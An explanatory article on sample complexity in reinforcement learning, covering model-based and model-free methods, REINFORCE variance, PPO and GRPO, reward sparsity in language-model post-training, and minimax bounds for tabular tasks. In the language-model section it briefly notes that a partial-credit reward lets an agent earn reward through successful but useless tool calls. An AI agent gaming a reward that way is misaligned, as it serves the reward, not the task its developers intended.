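# Sample complexity in model-based and model-free reinforcement learning

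## Samples, policies and models: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving rewards. Its methods fall roughly into two families. Model-free methods learn what to do directly from experience. Model-based methods first learn to predict how the environment responds to actions, then use the predictions to plan or to practise. The families differ in how much computing they do and in how much real experience they need to reach a good result, which researchers call sample complexity. Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to games, robots, power systems, healthcare and the fine-tuning of language models, and in several of these fields real experience is hard to collect.

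### A robot in a corridor

A robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. There is a charger in cell 5. At each step the robot can move left or right (moving left in cell 1 bumps it into the wall). Reaching the charger earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. Every other step earns 0. The robot knows none of this in advance.

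The standard formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (the cells), a set of actions (left and right), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the wheels slip one time in ten, moving right from cell 3 leads to cell 4 with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot in cell 3 with probability 0.1. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

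A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is choosing by coin toss. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ for every step of delay: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9 and wheels that never slip, a robot that always goes right collects its reward of 1 on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. If it wastes two steps on the way, the return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

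Such an agent effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. This effective horizon is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is proportional to the number of steps over which a reward loses half its weight, which is about 7 and 69 steps in these two cases. If no single reward exceeds 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ).

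The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. For "always go right", the values of cells 1 to 4 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The Q-function gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. In cell 3, going right is worth 0.9, while going left first and right from then on is worth 0.729. An agent with the Q-function of the best policy needs nothing else to choose its actions, since it can take the one with the highest value in each state. A learned estimate of either function is called a critic.

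These values satisfy a recursion called the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Cell 3 has value 0.9 because cell 4 has value 1. A learner can therefore work out a state's value from the next state's value, without waiting for the episode to end.

A sample is one real step of interaction, for example (cell 3, right, reward 0, cell 4). Sample complexity is the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. It therefore depends on two tolerances, one for the error and one for the chance of failure. For the corridor, one might require a policy worth at least 0.7 from cell 1 in 95 out of 100 training runs. Experimenters usually report something looser, such as the average score after a fixed number of steps.

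### What one real step is worth

Suppose the robot happens to walk straight to the charger on its first attempt, which gives four samples. We can follow the third, the step from cell 3 to cell 4, through three different learners.

A policy-gradient learner stores its policy as adjustable probabilities, say a 50% chance of going right in every cell. When the episode ends, it computes the return that followed each action, which for this step is 0.9, and raises the probability of going right in cell 3 in proportion to that return. It then discards the sample, because its formula uses data from the current policy to estimate how changing that policy would alter the return, and the update has just changed the policy. Learning only from the current policy's own data is called on-policy learning. One episode gives a noisy estimate, so the learner has to average over many episodes.

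A Q-learner keeps a table of Q-values, all zero at the start, and after each sample makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a step size (1 in this example). When the robot steps from cell 3 to cell 4, every value in cell 4 is still zero, so the update does nothing. The next step reaches the charger and sets the value of going right in cell 4 to 1. Only now does the earlier sample carry useful information. If the learner has kept it in a replay buffer, a store of past samples, it can run the update again and set cell 3 to 0.9, and then do the same for cells 2 and 1. Four real steps and three repeated updates solve the corridor. Without the buffer, the value creeps back by one cell per episode, and the robot has to walk the corridor four times, which is at least 16 real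 steps. Reuse is legitimate here because the update is off-policy: it remains valid whichever policy gathered the sample.

A model-based learner uses the same sample to improve a world model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. The simplest version is a table of counts. If the robot has tried going right in cell 3 ten times and reached cell 4 nine times, the estimated probability is 0.9. When a table would be too large, a neural network can replace it. The learner then uses the model to generate imagined steps. It picks a cell and an action, looks up the predicted outcome, and updates its values or its policy as if the step had really happened. It can also chain predictions into a longer sequence, called a rollout, along a route that the robot has never followed from start to finish.

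A model can also generalise. From a few moves in cells 1 and 2, a learner might infer that "right" adds one to the cell number, and so predict the move from cell 3 before the robot has got there. (The corresponding rule for "left" predicts a cell 0, on the far side of the wall.)

Imagined steps add no new facts about the corridor, because the model generates them from what it took from the real samples and the assumptions its designer built in. They let the learner make fuller use of the samples it has, but this requires more computation. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, define planning in these terms, as any use of extra computation, without extra data, to improve predictions or behaviour.

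### Dyna

Training on a mixture of real and simulated steps goes back to Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. Each pass through its inner loop uses either a real or a simulated step. The program picks a state and an action, then gets the outcome from the world if the step is real or from the model if it is simulated. After a real step, it updates the model. It then applies the same learning rule to its values and policy for both kinds of step.

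Sutton tested this in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, using a maze of 6 by 9 cells with a reward only at the goal. The learners took 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, and Sutton averaged each learning curve over 100 runs. With 100 hypothetical steps, the learner had a policy covering much of the maze halfway through its second trip, and was generally following the shortest path by its fourth. With none, each trip added only one more step to the policy, as in the corridor.

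In another experiment, Sutton opened a shortcut in the maze after 3,000 steps while leaving the old route intact. Two of three Dyna variants never found it, because their models did not contain the shortcut and so planning did not lead them to it. The variant that did find it added a bonus to actions it had not tried for a long time. This extra exploration slightly lowered its rate of reward before the change. Sutton acknowledged that these were small problems, with states few enough to list in a table and always fully known to the learner.

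A learner can also use its model to choose each action as it acts. In model-predictive control (MPC), it uses the model to search for a good short sequence of actions, carries out the first one, and then searches again from the state it reaches. A replay buffer is little help with this, because in a rich environment it will hardly ever contain the exact current state. Even if it did, it would record only what followed the action the learner took, not what would have followed the alternatives.

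### Paying in samples or in computing

Taking a hundred imagined steps for every real one requires a hundred extra predictions and a hundred extra updates. In the corridor, this takes almost no computation. When the model is a large neural network that predicts the next screen of a video game, a single imagined step takes substantial computation, and van Hasselt and colleagues note that drawing an old sample from a buffer typically takes much less. Chen and colleagues also list higher memory use and heavier computation as drawbacks of model-based methods. Whether the extra memory and computation are worthwhile depends on how difficult or expensive it is to take a real step.

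Collecting samples on a physical robot is slow because the robot acts in real time. At ten actions per second, a million samples take about 28 hours of uninterrupted running, and in practice someone has to stop to put the robot back at the start, recharge it and repair it. An untrained policy can also do damage, and in a clinical trial it could harm patients.

Samples are easier to collect in a fast simulator, which never wears out, resets instantly and can run as many parallel copies. At 10,000 steps per second, the same million samples take 100 seconds, so a learner that uses more samples but needs little computation per update may well finish first. Most benchmark experiments run in simulators but still count simulated steps as samples, because the simulator stands in for an environment where steps would be slow or expensive. The method that needs the fewest samples on such a benchmark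 therefore may not take the least time or money.

### Three ways to get data

The number of samples a learner needs also depends on how it is allowed to collect them. Theorists mostly study three settings, and both model-based and model-free methods exist for each.

The most generous setting gives the learner access to a *generative model*. The learner may name any state and action and receive a random next state drawn from the true probabilities. In the corridor, this would mean trying "left" a hundred times, with the robot placed in cell 3 before each try, then doing the same for the other seven combinations of cell and action, for 800 samples in all. The name can be misleading because the "model" is the real environment, or an exact simulator of it, rather than something the agent has learned. Chen and colleagues call the setting a substantial simplification. It is useful for studying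 how much information learning requires, because it removes the problem of reaching informative states.

In *online* learning, the robot can learn about cell 4 only by walking there. It must divide its steps between exploring and exploiting what it already knows. If cell 2 held a small reward, a robot that settled for it early would never discover the charger.

In *offline* learning, the agent receives a fixed log of past steps and cannot collect more. If the log comes from a controller that always drove right, it contains no left moves, and more computation cannot show where they lead. The difficulty is coverage, since the policy to be evaluated may visit states or take actions that the log barely contains.

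### Large states and many joints

Five cells and two actions fit in a small table, but most interesting tasks do not. These tasks are usually called "high-dimensional". A state is high-dimensional when it takes many numbers to describe, and an action is high-dimensional when the agent must set many quantities at once.

Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot and a common benchmark, is a modest example. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes its configuration by the angles of six joints. Dividing each angle into ten positions gives a million combinations, and adding ten possible speeds per joint raises that to a trillion. The number of actions also grows exponentially with the number of joints. With three torque settings per joint, six joints allow 729 actions and twenty joints allow about 3.5 billion. Even for six joints, there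 are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible ten-step plans.

Camera images give far more possible states. The number of possible 64 by 64 greyscale images, with 256 shades per pixel, has 9,865 digits. A learner can visit only a tiny fraction of these states, so it has to generalise from the ones it has seen, usually with a neural network.

The raw count overstates the difficulty because real tasks have structure. The corridor robot's camera produces a great many different images, but nearly all that matters in them is which of five cells the robot is in. A learner that finds such a compact summary, called a latent state, has a much smaller problem to solve. Vernade and colleagues use the structure of Half-Cheetah's joints by approximating each joint with its own simple equation and putting everything else, including the nonlinear effects, into a disturbance term. The description then grows linearly with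 the number of joints rather than exponentially, and it remains useful as long as the disturbance is small.

### Where the line runs between the families

The distinction between model-based and model-free learning is not sharp. In a world without chance, a perfect model queried only at states and actions the robot has already tried would return exactly what the Q-learner's replay buffer returns. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that DQN, a well-known Q-learning method for video games that nearly everyone calls model-free, fits their general template for model-based learning if a replay buffer counts as a limited kind of model. In a small grid world, they also found that a Q-learner with replay and a Dyna learner with a neural-network model benefited about equally from extra updates per real step.

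Chen and colleagues instead distinguish model-free from model-based methods by memory use, following a convention among theorists. A method is model-free if it needs substantially less storage than a full description of the environment, however many samples it has collected. For the corridor, a full table of transition probabilities has 40 entries (four cells where the robot acts, two actions, five possible next cells), while a table of Q-values has 8. Plain Q-learning is clearly model-free by this test, but a Q-learner that kept every sample would eventually need too much storage to qualify.

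The more common usage classifies methods by what they learn. A model-based method learns a predictor that it can query about states and actions it has not tried, and uses it to plan or to generate training data. By this definition, Q-learning with replay is model-free. This division is more helpful for counting samples because it separates two easily confused sources of savings: reusing old samples, which a replay buffer allows, and predicting steps that were never taken, which requires a model.

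## Theory: why policy-gradient methods need many samples

A plain policy-gradient learner does not reuse old samples or predict new steps, so it needs many samples. This is easiest to see in REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 and which underlies most later policy-gradient methods.

### Deriving REINFORCE

The policy takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), which depends on adjustable parameters θ. In the corridor, θ might be one number per cell. An episode τ has H steps and a return R(τ). The learner needs the gradient of the expected return J, which gives the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest.

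The expected return is a sum over all possible episodes, each contributing its probability times its return. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so

∇J = Σ ∇P(τ) R(τ)

The learner cannot compute this sum directly, because it would have to list every episode and know how the environment responds in each. The log-derivative trick, which Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, count among the foundational tools of the field, turns the sum into an average. Since ∇log P(τ) = ∇P(τ)/P(τ), we can replace ∇P(τ) with P(τ) ∇log P(τ):

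∇J = Σ P(τ) ∇log P(τ) R(τ) = E[∇log P(τ) R(τ)]

Here E means the average over episodes, which the learner can estimate by running some.

The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero, and only the policy's terms remain:

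∇J = E[R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Each term ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ), called a score, is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. For example, if the probability of going right is a logistic function of one parameter and currently equals 50%, the score is +0.5 for going right and −0.5 for going left.

One refinement removes some noise at no cost. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, and the score averages to zero over the policy's own choices (here, half of +0.5 plus half of −0.5). Multiplying a score by an earlier reward therefore adds nothing on average, and the learner can drop those products. This leaves

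∇J = E[Σₜ Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

where Gₜ, the reward-to-go, is the part of the return that came from step t onward.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many episodes is the true gradient, but the estimate from a single episode can point the wrong way. Suppose the robot goes left from cell 3, turns round and reaches the charger. The update makes that left move more likely because a positive return followed it. The learner can discover that left was the worse choice only by averaging in episodes where the robot went right at once and collected a less discounted reward.

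### Where the noise comes from

Long episodes make the estimate noisier. Scores from different steps are uncorrelated, so the mean square of their sum over H steps is at most CH, where C bounds the mean square of one score. If the return never exceeds 1, the variance of the estimate is also at most CH. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives this bound for tasks with one bounded reward at the end. When rewards accumulate at every step, the return can grow to H and enters the variance squared, so standard bounds grow as H³. Discounting reduces this growth. In the bound from *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019), the return contributes at most the square of the effective horizon, and one factor of episode length remains. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that independent, zero-mean reward noise leaves REINFORCE unbiased but adds a variance term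 whose bound grows in proportion to the horizon.

These are upper bounds, and the actual noise could be much lower. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, calculated the ratio of the variance to the squared length of the true gradient exactly for systems with linear dynamics and normally distributed actions. This ratio can grow exponentially with the horizon when the policy leaves the system unstable. It also typically rises as the policy improves, because the best policy in these systems has no randomness and the scores grow without limit as the spread of the actions shrinks. The gradient estimates can therefore be noisiest late in training, where stochastic gradient descent often failed to converge in their simulations.

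The estimator also adds noise by spreading credit over the whole episode. If a 200-step episode earns a single reward at the end, every action gets the same credit (apart from discounting). If only three of those actions decided the outcome, the other 197 contribute only noise to the gradient estimate.

The learner also ignores the information each next state gives about transitions. The environment's probabilities dropped out of the derivation, so REINFORCE needs no model, but its formula also has no place for this information. An episode in which the robot wanders between cells 1 and 4 without reaching the charger has zero return and produces zero gradient, whereas a learner that kept a table of transition counts could have updated it at every step.

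Finally, as in the corridor, the learner discards its episodes after every update.

### A worked example with 50 action dimensions

The number of action dimensions affects sample complexity even when an episode lasts one step. Suppose the agent's action a sets d motor torques at once and receives the reward c·a = c₁a₁ + … + c_d a_d, where the vector c is unknown. The policy draws a = θ + σz, where θ is the mean action, σ is the standard deviation in each dimension, and z is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. The expected reward is c·θ, so the true gradient with respect to θ is c.

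The score of this policy is (a − θ)/σ², which equals z/σ. To give REINFORCE the best possible conditions, let the learner subtract the exact expected reward c·θ from every reward it receives. What remains is σ(c·z), and multiplying by the score gives the estimate

ĝ = (c·z) z

The σ has cancelled, so exploring more widely does not help. The average of ĝ is c, because zᵢzⱼ averages 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. To find the variance, turn the axes so that c points along the first one. The mean square of ĝ is then

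|c|² E[z₁²(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²)] = |c|² (3 + d − 1) = (d + 2)|c|²

since the fourth power of a standard normal number averages 3. Subtracting |c|², the square of the mean, leaves a total variance of (d + 1)|c|².

Averaging N samples divides the variance by N, so the typical relative error in d dimensions is √((d + 1)/N). To reach a 10% error in 50 dimensions, the learner needs 51/0.01 = 5,100 samples.

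Each sample measures only the slope of the reward along one random direction, z. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes REINFORCE in this way, as a finite-difference approximation along random directions. In 50 dimensions, z is about 7 units long, and most of it is perpendicular to the reward gradient, c. These perpendicular parts cancel only when averaged over many samples.

Least squares can find the gradient from the same kind of data with a hundredth as many samples as REINFORCE. Fitting a linear reward with an unknown constant means finding 51 numbers, and 51 noiseless samples determine them exactly. The whole saving comes from assuming that the reward is linear. If the reward were curved, a linear fit to 51 samples would still pass through every one of them, so the fit would show no error even if its gradient were badly wrong. REINFORCE would still converge to the correct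 gradient.

### Baselines and critics

Subtracting a baseline, as in the example, introduces no bias as long as the baseline does not depend on the current action, because the score averages to zero. Without the baseline, the variance in the example is higher by d(c·θ)²/σ². If c has length 1, σ is 1 and the expected reward is 10, the learner then needs about 505,000 samples instead of 5,100.

The usual baseline is the value of the current state. The return minus this value estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. Learning the value requires a critic. A poor critic used only as a baseline makes the gradient estimate noisier but does not bias it.

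Replacing part of the return with the critic's prediction can introduce bias. The one-step version estimates the advantage as r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the critic. This removes the randomness of everything that happens after the next state, but if V(s′) is wrong, the gradient may be wrong on average, and more episodes will not fix it. Generalized advantage estimation compromises between this estimate and the full return. It mixes estimates that use one real reward before relying on the critic, two real rewards, and so on, with weights that shrink by a factor λ each time. Setting λ to 1 uses the full return and avoids this bias, while smaller values rely more on the critic.

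Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, has no critic. It runs several episodes from the same starting state and uses their average return as the baseline. Restarting from the same state is easy when that state is a written question, but harder when it is the exact position of a robot.

Wei and colleagues worked out when a critic is worthwhile. In their approximation, the cosine of the angle between a batch's gradient and the true gradient averages

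m / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the number of episodes in the batch, ν is the noise-to-signal ratio of one episode, and m is the cosine that an unlimited batch would reach. In the 50-dimensional example m is 1 and ν is 51, so a batch of 51 gives a cosine of about 0.71. A critic lowers ν but may also lower m, so it should help most when batches are small.

Their experiments mostly fit this prediction. In more than 1,200 training runs, they compared GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a critic. On Pendulum, which has one action dimension, GRPO led at every batch size from 4 upwards when episodes lasted 5 steps. On Half-Cheetah, with six action dimensions and 200-step episodes, the PPO variants that relied less on the critic's predictions still led with 65,536 episodes per batch. However, the critics received information hidden from the policy, an advantage that many real tasks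 would not offer.

### Reusing data: PPO and replay

PPO also gets more than one update out of each batch. For every action it computes the ratio ρ between the new policy's probability of taking that action and the old policy's. It then maximises

E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)]

where A is the estimated advantage and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2, and going right in cell 3 had probability 0.5 and turned out well. Once an update has raised its probability to 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 and this sample stops pushing it further. After several updates the learner collects a new batch.

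This approximates a trust region, a limit on how far the policy may move before it needs fresh data. An earlier method, Trust Region Policy Optimization, enforced the limit with a constraint that required more computation. Reusing data biases PPO's gradient, because clipping removes some samples and the ratio corrects for changed action probabilities but not for changes in which states the policy visits. Clipping also does not keep the policy inside the region. *ANO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sample beyond the boundary gives no feedback, so momentum in the optimiser can carry the policy further away. In the paper's stress test, raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut PPO's performance by 54.5%.

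Weighting old samples by ρ without clipping removes the bias, but the weights can vary enormously when data is kept for longer. *Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (2018) notes that the variance of the weights is always finite for two normal distributions of equal width. It can still be very large. If the mean action has moved by half a standard deviation in one dimension, the variance is e^0.25 − 1, or about 0.28, but if it has moved that far in each of 50 dimensions, the variance is about 268,000. The weights of successive steps also multiply, so longer episodes can increase the variance further.

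Variance-reduced policy gradients use such weights only between policies that are close together. The learner estimates the gradient accurately from one large batch, then uses small batches to estimate how it changes. The change is less noisy than the gradient itself because the errors at the two policies partly cancel. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) refines the scheme by measuring each change from the previous policy instead of from a fixed one. These methods save fewer samples when policy updates are large.

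Off-policy actor-critic methods avoid importance weights. They train a Q-function from a replay buffer, with updates much like those of Q-learning, and shift the policy towards actions with high Q-values. They can reuse a sample many times, but any error in the Q-function affects the policy.

### Taking the gradient through a model

With a differentiable model, the learner can estimate the gradient by computing how the predicted reward changes as the action changes, rather than by observing which random actions scored well. In the 50-dimensional example, the derivative of c·(θ + σz) with respect to θ is c for every z. If the learner already knows the reward function, one evaluation therefore gives the whole gradient with no variance.

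A learned model has to be fitted to samples, and errors in the slopes of its predictions bias the gradient. The model can predict rewards closely and still get their slopes wrong. Long episodes add another difficulty because the derivative passes through every predicted step. If each step magnifies a small change by 10%, a hundred steps magnify it almost 14,000 times.

### How fast policy gradients converge

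Noisy gradient estimates are only one reason policy-gradient methods need many samples. Even with the exact gradient, a learner has to take many steps, which theorists count separately as iterations. Most results concern softmax policies, which have one parameter for each state-action pair and make an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its parameter.

*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier convergence results for softmax policy gradient. Agarwal and colleagues had proved that the method eventually reaches the best policy, but gave no rate. Mei and colleagues then showed that it reaches an error of ε in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε. The constant of proportionality depends on the lowest probability that the policy gives to a best action at any point in training, so the guarantee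 is almost useless if that probability becomes tiny.

Li and colleagues showed that the problem is real. They built an MDP with at most three actions per state in which the number of iterations is at least about

(1/η) |S|^(2^(c/(1 − γ)))

where η is the step size, |S| is the number of states and c is a constant. This is exponential in a quantity that is itself exponential in the effective horizon. The policy starts out uniform, episodes start evenly across all states, and the target is only an average error of 0.07. The states form a chain in which each main state must wait for earlier ones to settle, and its convergence time is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time taken two states before. If one state took 1,000 iterations, the state two places on would take about 32,000, the next such state 5.6 million, and the one after that 13 billion.

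The construction is a worst case, and ordinary tasks may be much easier. For linear control, researchers have proved far better guarantees. But the learner in this example already has exact gradients, so neither a better critic nor a perfect model would help it under the same update rule. The natural policy gradient avoids the problem by measuring the size of a step by the change in action probabilities rather than in parameters. It needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)²ε) iterations, regardless of the number of states. Li and colleagues see this as one reason that PPO, which descends from the natural policy gradient, succeeds in practice.

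### One bit per episode in language models

Developers also use policy gradients to train language models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The state is the text so far, and an action is the next token, a word or fragment of one. When a model answers a question without tools, the next state is the old text plus the new token, so there are no unknown transitions for a world model to learn. Agents that use websites or software face an unknown environment, and some researchers train them inside learned environments. The reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Researchers in this area usually count whole responses as samples, each made up of many steps.

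A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information per episode, and usually less. If the model passes with probability p, the outcome carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. The essay *bits per sample* compares this with supervised learning, where the model is given the correct answer and gains −log₂ p bits. At a pass rate of 50%, both give one bit. At 1%, pass/fail gives 0.08 bits and the correct answer gives 6.6. At a pass rate of one in 100,000, pass/fail gives less than a five-thousandth of a bit.

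Long responses spread this bit over many tokens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates the yield at under one bit per 10,000 tokens for long reasoning and under one bit per million tokens for long agent tasks, compared with about three bits per token through most of pretraining. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn and don't measure how much it actually learns or how useful that is.

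Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports an experiment that fits the low estimate. The lab trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplies at most 320,000 bits. Training about 3 million added parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion. This is only weak evidence for the exact figure, since 3 million parameters could hold far more than 320,000 bits.

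Yet reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten updates, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). The essay, which is openly speculative, suggests that the few bits of information from rewards have a large effect because they all concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with it. Pretraining has already supplied the language, the facts and a range of plausible solutions, so the reward only has to make the good solutions more common. An agent learning a video game from scratch, by contrast, must learn everything from its rewards.

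Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, quantify this for a simplified model with fixed features and one correct response per question. If the pretrained base model gives the correct response with probability α, a variant of policy gradient needs a number of reward checks that grows roughly as 1/α + 1/ε, where ε is the remaining error. For α = 0.01, the first term is 100. For a model choosing uniformly among 100,000 tokens, a particular ten-token answer has probability 10⁻⁵⁰, so the first term is 10⁵⁰, far more checks than any training run could make. They also prove that when the base model does little better than chance on a question, the number of checks required can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

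Checking every token as the model writes it avoids this exponential growth. In the ten-token case, finding the right token at each position takes at most about a million checks. Such process rewards require a person or system that can judge unfinished work, which is often harder than judging the result.

Partial credit can also help when every attempt fails. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so without partial credit it learns nothing from a group of failures. With a 1% pass rate and 16 attempts, that happens 85% of the time. *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents, adds 0.1 for each successful tool call and subtracts 0.1 for each failed one, so that failed attempts can receive different rewards. This changes the objective, since an agent can earn reward by making successful but useless calls. Written criticism can also make failed attempts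 more useful. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports that feeding critiques of earlier attempts back to the learner more than halved the steps to convergence, though its information-theoretic explanation is assumed rather than measured.

Not all the remedies from games and robots carry over to language models. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that critics and replay buffers do worse than GRPO there, because a finely tuned model tolerates very little bias. Wei and colleagues' results support this only in part. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, GRPO overtook the PPO variant that relied most on its critic once batches reached 1,024 responses, but PPO generally led in small batches. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, GRPO caught up only at 2,048 responses, though they had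 the resources for just one training run per setting.

Policy-gradient training can be slow even from a good base model, because it can suppress the model's best responses. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a single question that the base model answers optimally at least one time in six. Drawing a handful of responses and keeping the best would solve it, but REINFORCE can need a number of updates exponential in 1/√ε, even with exact gradients. The update to each response is proportional to how often the model already gives it, so a common, fairly good response can gain probability faster than a rarer, better one and displace it. The average reward keeps rising while the best response becomes exponentially rare.

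A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from the base model, but Huang and colleagues prove that this does not prevent the collapse. A penalty weak enough to allow the necessary improvement is also too weak to protect the best response. They instead use a strong penalty and regularly reset its reference point to the latest policy, so that the model improves in small, safe stages. For softmax policies with fixed features and a reward linear in those features, they prove that a version of PPO with such resets needs a number of responses that grows in proportion to the average number the base model takes to produce an optimal one, and as 1/ε³, where ε is the remaining error.

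## Theory: how many samples suffice when states and actions can be listed

REINFORCE does not use the information each next state gives about the environment. When a task has few enough states and actions to list in a table, theorists can calculate how many samples a learner needs if it uses that information, and determine whether it has to build a model to do so. The clearest results assume a generative model, which lets the learner try any action in any state.

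### The plug-in method

The simplest model-based learner tries every action in every state N times and counts where it lands. Its estimate of the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s is

P̂(s′ | s, a) = (number of tries that led to s′) / N

The learner then plans as if these fractions were the true probabilities. Statisticians call this a plug-in method because it plugs an estimate into a formula meant for the true quantity. A common way to plan is value iteration, which starts with every value at zero and repeatedly sweeps through the states, using the Bellman equation to set each value to the best that any action offers. Each sweep shrinks the remaining error by a factor of γ.

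In the corridor, where the wheels slip one time in ten, ten tries of "right" in cell 3 might include two slips. The model's probability of moving without a slip is then 0.8 instead of the true 0.9. Its values are slightly wrong, but "always go right" is still the best plan.

Suppose a task has S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues prove that the plug-in method finds, with high probability, a policy within ε of the best one from every starting state, using about

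SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples. (This and the counts that follow leave out constants and logarithms.) Take a million states, ten actions and γ = 0.9. No return can exceed 10, so ε = 1 allows an error of a tenth of the maximum. The learner needs 1,000 draws for each of the ten million state-action pairs, or 10¹⁰ samples. A simulator running at 10,000 steps per second would produce them in about 12 days.

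### Why no method can need fewer

A machine with two states shows where the cube comes from. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while it runs, and after each step it breaks down permanently with probability q. Its value while running is 1/(1 − γ + γq), which is 7.5 when γ = 0.9 and q = 0.037.

The learner has to estimate q from trials. In 1,000 trials it sees about 37 breakdowns, give or take 6, which leaves an error of about 0.3 in the value. If the effective horizon is ten times longer, with γ = 0.99 and q = 0.0034 so that the machine has a similar chance of surviving to the horizon, the same error in q changes the value 110 times as much. Breakdowns are also rarer, which reduces the variance of the estimate of q by a factor of about 11. The number of trials needed is proportional to the variance times the square of the value's sensitivity to q, so the learner needs 110²/11, or about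 1,100, times as many trials for the same accuracy, which is close to ten cubed.

Much of this growth comes from requiring the same absolute accuracy even though the returns are ten times larger. If ε stays at a tenth of the maximum return, the number of samples grows only in proportion to the effective horizon.

Chen and colleagues turn the example into a lower bound by comparing two machines with slightly different breakdown probabilities. After too few trials, the data from the two look alike, so any method must get at least one of them wrong too often. They then build a task from S − 1 such machines, each with A buttons, where one button may make a breakdown slightly less likely. Trying one button gives no information about any other, so the learner must test them all, and the bound is again SA/((1 − γ)³ε²). Azar and colleagues first proved this bound in 2013.

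Theorists call such a bound minimax because it describes the best guarantee any method can give on the hardest task. Chen and colleagues state their bound for ε below 1/32 of the maximum return. An ε of 1 with γ = 0.9 is outside that range, so the figure of 10¹⁰ shows how the bound scales and isn't an exact limit.

### A good policy from a poor model

The full transition table in the million-state example has 10¹³ entries, a thousand times the number of samples. Each row has a million entries, and 1,000 draws can make at most 1,000 of them non-zero. Suppose an action scatters the agent evenly over all million states. The true probability of each is one in a million, but the model gives about 1,000 states a probability of about 0.001 and the rest zero. Every entry is therefore wrong, and the absolute errors in the row add up to about 1.998, out of a maximum of 2.

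This does little harm, because the planner uses the entries only to average the values of the possible next states. Those values lie between 0 and 10, so the average over 1,000 random draws is typically within 0.16 of the true average. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people can give a good estimate of the average opinion of a million, though the pollster has no information about almost all of them individually.

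Estimating the rows accurately would take far more samples. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, calculates that it takes about S²A/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), which is 10¹⁷ in the example. The guarantee would be stronger, since the model would then predict the value of every policy correctly at the same time. Finding one good policy mainly requires accurate averages of a single function, the value function of the best policy, which does not depend on the data. There are only SA of these averages to estimate.

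Small errors in these averages can still add up over the horizon, but the next state's value cannot be as uncertain as its range allows at every step. The variance of the whole discounted return is the sum of the discounted contributions from individual steps, and it cannot exceed the square of the maximum return. In the example, about ten steps share a total of at most 100, so they contribute at most about 10 each on average. Assuming maximum uncertainty at every step gives a bound with (1 − γ)⁴ in the denominator. Both Jamieson and Chen et al. use the limit on total variance to remove one factor of the horizon from this bound.

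A harder problem is that the planner chooses its policy with the same data used to build the model. If an action's samples happen to land in good states more often than they would on average, the action looks better than it is, and a planner that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick these overestimated actions. The polling argument does not cover this, because the value function in the learned model depends on the samples.

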